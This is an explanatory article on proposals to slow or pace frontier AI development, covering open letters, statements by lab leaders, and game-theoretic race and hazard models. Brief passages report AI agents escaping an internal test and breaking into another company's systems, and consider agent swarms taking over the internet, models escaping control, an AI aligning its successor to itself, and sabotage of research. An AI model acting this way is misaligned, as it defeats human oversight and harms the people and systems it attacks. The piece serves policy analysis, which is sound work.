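# Whether to slow AI research and investment: funding restraint and review before publication

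## What does slowing AI mean, and who is asking for it?

Slowing AI means deliberately developing the most capable AI systems more slowly than companies could. Supporters mostly want to give researchers time to learn how to control such systems and governments time to prepare. Opponents answer that slowing down would also delay cures and economic growth, and that rivals, above all in China, might not slow down. Until a few years ago hardly anyone worked on the idea, even among people who feared AI. By late 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a call to prepare for it, and leaders of the biggest American labs had endorsed some version of it.

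Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. That work takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run models. Capability research makes models able to do more. Safety research makes them less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside it) and testing. Algorithmic progress means methods that get the same capability from less compute, so developers can do more with the same chips over time.

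Most of the 2026 proposals aim to slow automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing their successors. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, divides this work into software engineering, where models write the code that runs experiments, and research taste, where they decide which experiments are worth trying. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will come by 2028. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has a simple forecast in which AI does over 99% of these tasks by 2032. Progress could become much faster if each generation of models builds the next, a process called recursive self-improvement, but the size of the speed-up is harder to estimate than the trend towards automation.

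### Five meanings of "slowing"

People who say "slow down AI" can mean quite different things, and it is possible to want one of them and dislike the rest.

- Investors, governments or the companies themselves can put less money into AI. Money acts at one remove, by buying chips and paying researchers, and a general cut hits safety research too unless the funder spares it.
- Governments can limit compute, for instance by restricting who may make, sell or buy advanced chips.
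- Researchers and companies can adopt pre-publication review, in which somebody assesses the risks of a finding, method or model before its makers release it. They may then publish it, withhold it, or let it out in steps. This mostly slows everybody else, since the lab that made the discovery still has it.
- Companies or governments can pace development, which means limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping the work.
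- They can stop it. A pause is temporary. A ban has no end date, or ends only when somebody meets its conditions, and a pause with conditions that nobody can meet is a ban in practice.

Pacing is the least clearly defined of these terms. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes it to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear within a given jurisdiction, which could at least be measured. The Institute for Progress calls the term vague, and under its own version of pacing, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

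### Changing the order of inventions

Much of the theory goes back to *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so some people will evade a ban. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single violation could end humanity if the banned technology is a weapon that copies itself. Bostrom thought people could still change how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps in which order. He argued that they should therefore slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of other technologies. He called this differential technological development. In biotechnology, it would mean getting vaccines,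 antiviral drugs and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible.

Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, on the list of things to speed up, which is odd given how people use the idea now. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having it early would help with other risks, such as nanotechnology. The principle therefore supports slowing AI only if one also judges that AI is itself one of the main dangers and that protective work would progress further if capabilities were delayed.

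Bostrom later addressed the objection that funding cuts are pointless because somebody else will do the work. *Differential technological development*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his response from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. His "technological completion conjecture" holds that, as long as research continues, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology allows. Even if this is true, it still matters when they obtain it, who gets there first and in what circumstances, and funding affects all of these. Bostrom also notes that scientists almost never raise the objection when a government proposes to *increase* their funding, though it would apply just as well. He suspects a self-serving bias but also offers a more charitable explanation. If a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger harm to everybody,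 a country that expects the harm regardless may as well take the benefit, but the harm will occur if every country reasons this way.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, complained in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people who feared extinction from AI would take on the enormous technical problem of making it safe but dismissed slowing it as too ambitious. She counted three things as slowing: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, shifting effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until there is strong confidence in their safety.

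Her list of methods begins with individuals declining to spend their careers or money on advancing AI. They can also persuade researchers, funders and chip makers to do the same, or press those who disagree through negotiation, payments or public criticism. Funders can shift investment from building large, poorly understood systems to understanding them. Regulators can reduce the supply of compute. Labs can publish less of what helps their rivals, and a journal could verify a result, announce that it exists and record who found it first, without printing the details. Researchers can also agree in advance on precautions for particular situations, as biologists working on recombinant DNA did at the Asilomar conference.

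Grace thought much of the pessimism about slowing AI came from treating every force as either negligible or unstoppable. On that view, a regulation that misses one dangerous project is worthless. Societies have held back human cloning and nuclear energy despite their likely economic value. Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be a strong "probably".

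### From a six-month pause to pacing

Three months after Grace's essay, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter asked that the pause be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments impose a moratorium if this could not happen quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not mean to stop all AI research, or the use of systems already on the market. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signers. The letter drew 31,810 signatures,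 but no major lab paused.

Employees of the leading AI labs published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, after agents running on OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into another company's systems earlier that month. It has 1,386 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, that AI capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They want the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

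*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network had talked to many of the signers and found that "they don't want a pause". They are not asking anyone to slow down yet, but they want to be able to slow down later, with a third party to check that everyone does.

That wording allowed people who disagree about nearly everything else to sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, collected some of their reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Dean Ball of OpenAI does not know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary, but thinks it negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Leo Gao thinks survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Mowshowitz thinks the letter's ambiguity is deliberate and correct. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which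 has long warned of extinction from AI, thinks it plays down the danger. He argues that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it. The signers were a small minority of staff. One early count, using staff totals from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed. But senior people signed at a much higher rate, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

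Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, and that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adapts (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was the July incident. It hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.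 This is his personal judgement about a system that does not exist yet, and the case for urgency depends heavily on it.

Pacing, as Amodei uses the term, means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. It does not require halting training. He first wants evaluators embedded in every frontier company, a step Anthropic committed to at once. He then wants common limits among companies in democratic countries, followed by coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them.

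*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the reactions to the essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. The four men had endorsed a slower pace without settling how slow, which commits their companies to very little.

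### Who wants what

Some people want AI developers to stop. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which has 134,015 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill with a similar demand. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that it would prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations. Several current employees of AI companies support the bill, but it has little chance in a Republican Congress. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to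 pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) explains why pacing does not satisfy this camp. Olle Häggström, a mathematician, imagines someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei advises the driver to slow to 50, while Häggström wants the driver to stop. After Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, Häggström changed the speed Amodei advises from 50 to 85.

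Amodei, Altman and Hassabis want pacing, and so do the legislators in the New York State Assembly (2026) who asked the labs in September to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his follow-up of 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that careful developers can make it safe. The main dispute is over how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks getting the risk very low will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would therefore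 pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard for an international deal. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

The Institute for Progress makes the most detailed case for preparation alone. It wants the government to work out now which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and to set thresholds. If a company crossed one, incentives would shift its chips and staff towards safety research or towards spreading existing AI. Meanwhile, the institute recommends 23 measures it considers worthwhile even if the danger never comes, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and technology for checking what data centres are doing. It is partly worried that politicians who face a frightened public without a plan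 may do something crude, like ban new data centres. The plan depends on somebody noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold, and the institute itself asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress stays exponential.

Others want no slowdown, and in the autumn of 2026 the White House was closest to their position. President Trump met the heads of the technology companies on 29 September, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. David Sacks, a former Trump official, had argued on the day of Amodei's essay that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. He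 dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government; otherwise, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. China also objected to the proposal, calling it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Some arguments on this side don't depend on distrust. Grace listed several in 2022 before answering them. Pressure to slow down may work best on the most careful developers and leave the reckless ones ahead. Safety research may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, so a delay years earlier would help little. And advanced AI might reduce other threats to humanity by more than the risk it adds, which was Bostrom's reason for wanting superintelligence early.

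## Why might competing companies go faster than they themselves want?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* pointed out that both men were racing to build the technology they wanted to slow.

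The usual explanation is that each company responds sensibly to what the others are doing. A company that reaches a more capable model first expects to win customers and profits from its rivals. If rushing makes a catastrophe more likely, other people bear most of the added risk, so the company weighs the whole gain against a fraction of the harm. It also can't easily spend less than its rivals, because with fewer chips it would have weaker models and lose customers, and then researchers and investors would prefer a company more likely to win. So each company spends more because the others do. This funding race may leave the companies in the same order as before, but with more capable models and less time to make them safe.

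If this is right, a limit on all the companies could leave them better off, while separate appeals to each would mostly fail. How far this is true depends on the strength of each pressure, which several researchers have tried to work out with models.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability level and then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is worth nothing to anyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a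 disaster.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, which matters more to it when enmity is high. But if it was going to win anyway, it has only made its own AI more dangerous. When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at a safety level of µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, e is the enmity, and µ is the range of capabilities. A high µ means skill counts for more than cutting corners. If the formula gives 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With µ and e both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level of one half, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, while five teams settle on one fifth, which gives an 80% chance.

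More teams usually means more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

The strangest result is that knowing more about capabilities can raise the risk of disaster. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. If neither team knows anything about capabilities, the formulas give no risk of disaster. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. This seems to count against making companies disclose how advanced their models are, but the teams in this model choose their precautions once and can't react to each other. Economists who dropped that assumption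 have reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) presents a quantitative model of a race between three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab spends 5% of its compute on safety research and divides the rest between capability research and serving customers. Finishing this period early brings a lab its rewards sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have.

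In Gan's model, the three racing labs put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same research share for all three, the share that maximized their combined payoff, ignoring harm to everyone else, would be 0.06%. The takeoff period would then last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. So even entirely selfish companies in this model would choose to take nearly six years, if something held all of them to it. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability would fall only to 47%.

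Gan reaches this result by asking how much a month of delay must reduce the danger for a lab to accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the danger in each month. When that sum is small, 0.01 is roughly one percentage point of risk. Under the common rule, a month's delay only postpones the rewards, so it is worthwhile if it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it requires three times that reduction. Delay also sets the lab back in the contest for the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 0.075. In total, the lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times what the common rule requires.

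It would be useful to know how much of the gap comes from the contest and how much from the danger that labs impose on each other. Gan removes one pressure at a time:

| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 33% |
| Arriving early no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
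| Common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

Racing carries a risk 69 percentage points higher than the common rule, and the share of that gap attributed to the contest depends on which pressure is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the risk by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. If each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average over both orders is 65%. The order matters because the pressures multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including the prize, were three times as large. Quoting the 91% alone therefore overstates what the model supports, though removing either pressure would slow the labs enormously. Gan also finds that publishing every discovery immediately would remove both pressures, but only under conditions that real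 releases don't meet.

These numbers describe a scenario, not estimates of what real labs would do. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose them by judgement. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then calculates how decisive the contest must be to make them do so. For the assumption to hold, a one-year head start has to multiply a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever speed the other pressures can't explain, so the model is weak evidence that the contest makes real companies race.

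If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the average share of the gap due to the contest drops to 44%. If it is below about 12%, the other pressures alone would push labs past the assumed speed. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5 to 10%, but argues that the probability given a full-speed takeoff should be higher than an unconditional one. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers along the way, so they lose little by waiting. A company with shareholders would find six years of near-standstill much harder to accept.

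Gan's model doesn't contain a funding race in the strict sense either, since compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closer. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. When the same resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, each one expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm it whether or not it took part.

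More money for each firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of competitors is above or below that critical number. Above it, more money makes AGI more dangerous, while below it, more money can make AGI safer because firms can afford to spend more on safety too. This complicates the case for cutting funding across the board, since only a handful of companies are at the frontier and nobody knows whether that is more or fewer than the critical number.

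### One company slowing alone

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its capability research to the 0.06% of compute that the common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the improvement that the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge would not last, because the restrained lab would gain by speeding up again.

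Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of them work, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The disagreement is partly about the size of the prize. In Gan's model, when one lab holds back slightly, its rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what each lab keeps anyway, and speed up if it is small. The three-lab example falls exactly between these two cases, so holding back slightly has no effect on rivals.

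Anthropic made something like a unilateral commitment in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In it, the company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic attributed the change to "a collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers. Semafor quoted an executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

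Writing for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had always been weaker than it sounded. An escape clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors had not adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. The promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive measures or a pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, but add that a company that believes only collective action works should push harder for regulation. Amodei called for common limits that September.

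### When rivals can hold back together

Even companies that care only about profit might not race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment and can see what the other has done. Safety knowledge improves steadily, but more slowly than the firms can advance at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time, and it becomes more likely as the leader gets further ahead of safety knowledge.

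The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks as its rival advances. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, because either would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can pace, and racing all the time is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are stable, and the firms get whichever one they expect. This middle range has width (1 − g)β, so the more a firm loses when its rival advances, the wider the range of dangers in which the two can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

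In one worked example from the middle range, a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The firm earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it had raced too, so slowing down is a mistake, though the difference is tiny. If the rival would stop racing once it caught up, the leader would do better to wait for it, and both could then advance at the speed of safety research. This only works if they start early enough, because a leader already far beyond what safety research can handle would lose so much by waiting that it prefers to race forever.

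In Gan's model, each firm chooses one speed and keeps to it, so none can threaten to resume racing if another cheats. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can make that threat, and it sustains a pacing arrangement in the middle range as long as they detect cheating quickly. When firms keep new AI models private before release, a cheat can build a lasting lead before its rival reacts, and pacing collapses if the delay is long enough. This is a reason to want outside evaluators inside the companies. Armstrong and his colleagues found that information made races more dangerous, but the teams in their model could use it only to decide how recklessly to compete.

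Distrust can also keep firms racing. In a second model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. If the suspicion is strong enough, both race until disaster strikes. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection of a rival's stop can do harm, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Detection has to become faster still before an early stop is stable again.

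### The "race to the top"

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. In what he calls a "race to the top," a company shows that responsible practices are possible and then uses market forces to spread them. His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

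There is some evidence that practices spread between companies. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy after Anthropic published the first one. The frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Adoption alone doesn't show whether recruits, regulators or something else persuaded those companies. Companies could also copy a weakened commitment, and Williams and Freund worry that others will use Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own.

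The larger difficulty is that Anthropic has to stay near the front. Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He thinks this is a poor trade because even Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate, and he notes that, by Amodei's account, a company could raise other companies' standards from second place. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

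Better safety practices can make a race faster. In Gan's model, if all three labs raised safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%, but a common rule with the same safety effort would cut it to 4%. Gan draws the same lesson for September's White House accord, whose audits don't limit speed. Competing on safety may well be worthwhile, but it is a poor substitute for agreeing on a pace.

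### Who gains from a slowdown?

A company in front might want everybody to slow down just to stay there. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for pacing, and argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt the testing and auditing it already does. Karpf thinks Amodei sincerely believes what he writes, but argues that Amodei's concern comes second to commercial ambition, since he was not worried enough to delay taking the company public.

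A company can benefit from a rule that also addresses a real danger, though, and the race models predict that this will often happen. Bueno de Mesquita, quoted by UChicago Harris, says firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. So the fact that Anthropic would benefit from a rule is little evidence about whether the rule is good.

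The design of a slowdown also affects whether it favours the leader. If everyone must slow down equally, as under Gan's common rule, the company in front keeps its lead. If the limit applies to capability, as when Fudenberg and Koh's leader waits at the highest level safety research can handle, the followers catch up. Karpf's suspicion therefore applies much more to the first design than to the second.

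The support of Altman and Musk would be odd if pacing helped only Anthropic, but it committed them to nothing, and Karpf, who considers Amodei sincere, does not say the same of either man. Their support also does not answer the broader charge of regulatory capture, because both men run established companies. Sacks made that charge, and Fudenberg and Koh report it from other critics.

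## Would extra time make AI safer?

Extra time makes AI safer only if people use it to develop protections. If safety researchers learn nothing during a one-year delay, equally dangerous models will arrive a year later, and people will still face any danger from existing models in the meantime.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the abilities to develop new capabilities safely and to forecast their risks. According to Carlsmith, the basic case for restraint is that safety progress takes time, and a developer who moves to the next stage too early may destroy humanity. Amodei hopes that a year or two would achieve a lot, while Lifland expects to need many years. Neither can settle this with data, because nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

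### When a month of delay helps

State hazard is the danger that builds up the longer a system exists, since a model that runs for longer has more chances to escape human control. Step hazard is the danger of each advance to a more capable model, whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares state hazard to the cold and thin air on a mountain, which do more harm the longer a climber stays, and step hazard to the risk of a fall, which depends on how far the climber climbs.

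Slower development spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases the risk that accumulates over time (state hazard) without changing the risk that comes with each advance (step hazard). A pause stops step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. So if safety research achieved nothing, slowing down would usually make a catastrophe more likely.

Gan compares the two effects using cumulative hazard, as in the race model, and converts the total, H, into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11% rather than 12% because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once. The difference between H and the probability grows as H rises, so a cumulative hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75%.

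That 75% is the same figure Gan uses in the race model, for an 18-month takeoff period at full speed. The catastrophe here is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. If a lab stops advancing for a month and later carries on exactly as it would have done, the month lowers cumulative hazard by about

mA − w

where A is all the hazard still ahead, m is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the hazard of running the current model for that month. At the start of the period, A is 1.386, m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so the month saves about 0.117. Near the end, the current model is very dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. From month 15.9 onwards, an extra month does more harm than good. By the end of the period the hazard is 1.2 a month, and another month at that level would carry a 70% chance of catastrophe.

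A plan to go at full speed and stop once the models become frightening would therefore stop at the worst moment if the lab kept running its most capable model during the pause. Capability never goes down in Gan's model, but a real company could switch off its newest AI and go back to an older one. Lifland and colleagues would want a company to do that if it caught an AI trying to align its successor to itself. Switching it off should remove much of the state hazard, although a thief could still run a stolen copy.

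### How much research would be enough?

Gan asks what it would take to meet two limits at once. The first caps the monthly hazard at about 1.6% for each of three companies, or 4.92% in total. The second caps the delay in reaching any level of capability at 12 months, since a rival country might overtake after that.

Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Safety researchers would have to halve that hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Each halving takes about 2.9 months with all of the lab's compute on safety research, so they would need at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay, but the lab also has to develop its models in that time. If safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 30 months even if the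 lab did nothing else, and no rule could meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

Extra compute speeds up safety research less than proportionally. A lab that normally uses 5% of its compute for safety research could use 20 times as much by switching all of it over, but in Gan's model it would learn only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of normal learning comes from studying models already in use, which needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half has diminishing returns to compute.

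In Gan's best plan, the lab puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months and doesn't advance its models. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Because compute doubles every six months, the lab has four times as much at each step as it would have had, so capability research that would have taken half its compute takes only an eighth. The other seven eighths go to safety research, which leaves nothing for customers until the period ends.

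This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. If research is as productive as Gan assumes, the probability is 2%.

The drop from 75% to 8% depends heavily on how Gan set the productivity of safety research. Gan started from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which good regulation cuts the risk from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause and solved for the productivity that would produce the 40%. At that productivity, a month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. The model therefore assumes that a year's delay helps a lot, so it can't also be evidence that delay helps. It is more useful for showing how productive safety research has to be before anyone can promise a given level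 of risk by a given date.

Gan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects fully against later ones. If half of that knowledge has lost its value by the end of the period, learning first and then replaying works only if research is about 7% more productive than Gan estimates. This may be the weakest point in the case for an early pause, because a method that controls today's models might not control a much more capable one.

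### Four ways to use a year

The AI Futures Project proposes four options for pacing American companies, which Lifland and colleagues order roughly from easiest to hardest to carry out.

- The government orders a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. It could enforce this by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Companies could still stockpile training data for later, and their staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.
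- Companies must spend minimum shares of their compute on customers and on published safety research. With minimums of 70% and 25%, only 5% would remain for capability research.
- Companies may use a model for AI research only some months after it finishes training, perhaps nine. This also delays the day when a model is capable enough to sabotage that research.
- Outside assessors estimate how much existential risk each company is creating, and the government caps it at, for example, 1% a month.

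They recommend choosing either the compute minimums or the lag, not both. They also admit that 1% a month is enormously high. For comparison, the US aviation regulator limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

Gan adjusts each option so that it uses a year of delay, then calculates how much it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75%. Gan also adds a version of the pause that moves capability compute into safety research, and a rule that takes compute for safety from customers without delaying anything. The table gives the reduction in percentage points, so a minus sign means catastrophe becomes more likely.

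| Rule | Main scenario | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety research speeds up as compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 12 | 6 | 17 |
| Pause, capability compute to safety research | 55 | 21 | 68 |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety research | 59 | 15 | 71 |
| Older models for AI research | 7 | −12 | 36 |
| Cap on monthly risk | 11 | −25 | 74 |
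| More safety research, no delay | 29 | 7 | 44 |

In the main scenario, the effect of a pause depends mostly on how the freed compute is used. A one-year pause lowers the risk by 55 points if the compute goes to safety research, but by only 12 if it goes to customers. Extra safety research without any pause lowers the risk more than a pause that frees compute for customers.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) finds that shifting more compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the probability from 75% to 51% without delaying any capability. For the same loss of service to customers, the best rule that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by at most one more percentage point. Someone who accepts these models could reasonably ask companies to spend more on safety before asking them to slow down. However, the larger reductions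 in the table require delay.

The cap on risk does surprisingly badly in the main scenario, given that Lifland and colleagues thought it the best option if the government could run it well. It slows a company only when its models approach the limit, so most of the extra months come when each month is most dangerous. But Lifland and colleagues want the extra time to come late, because more capable AIs could then help with safety research. The last column supports them, since the cap does better than every other rule if safety research speeds up as compute grows. Gan's lab also just slows down when it reaches the limit, whereas a real company might do more safety research beforehand.

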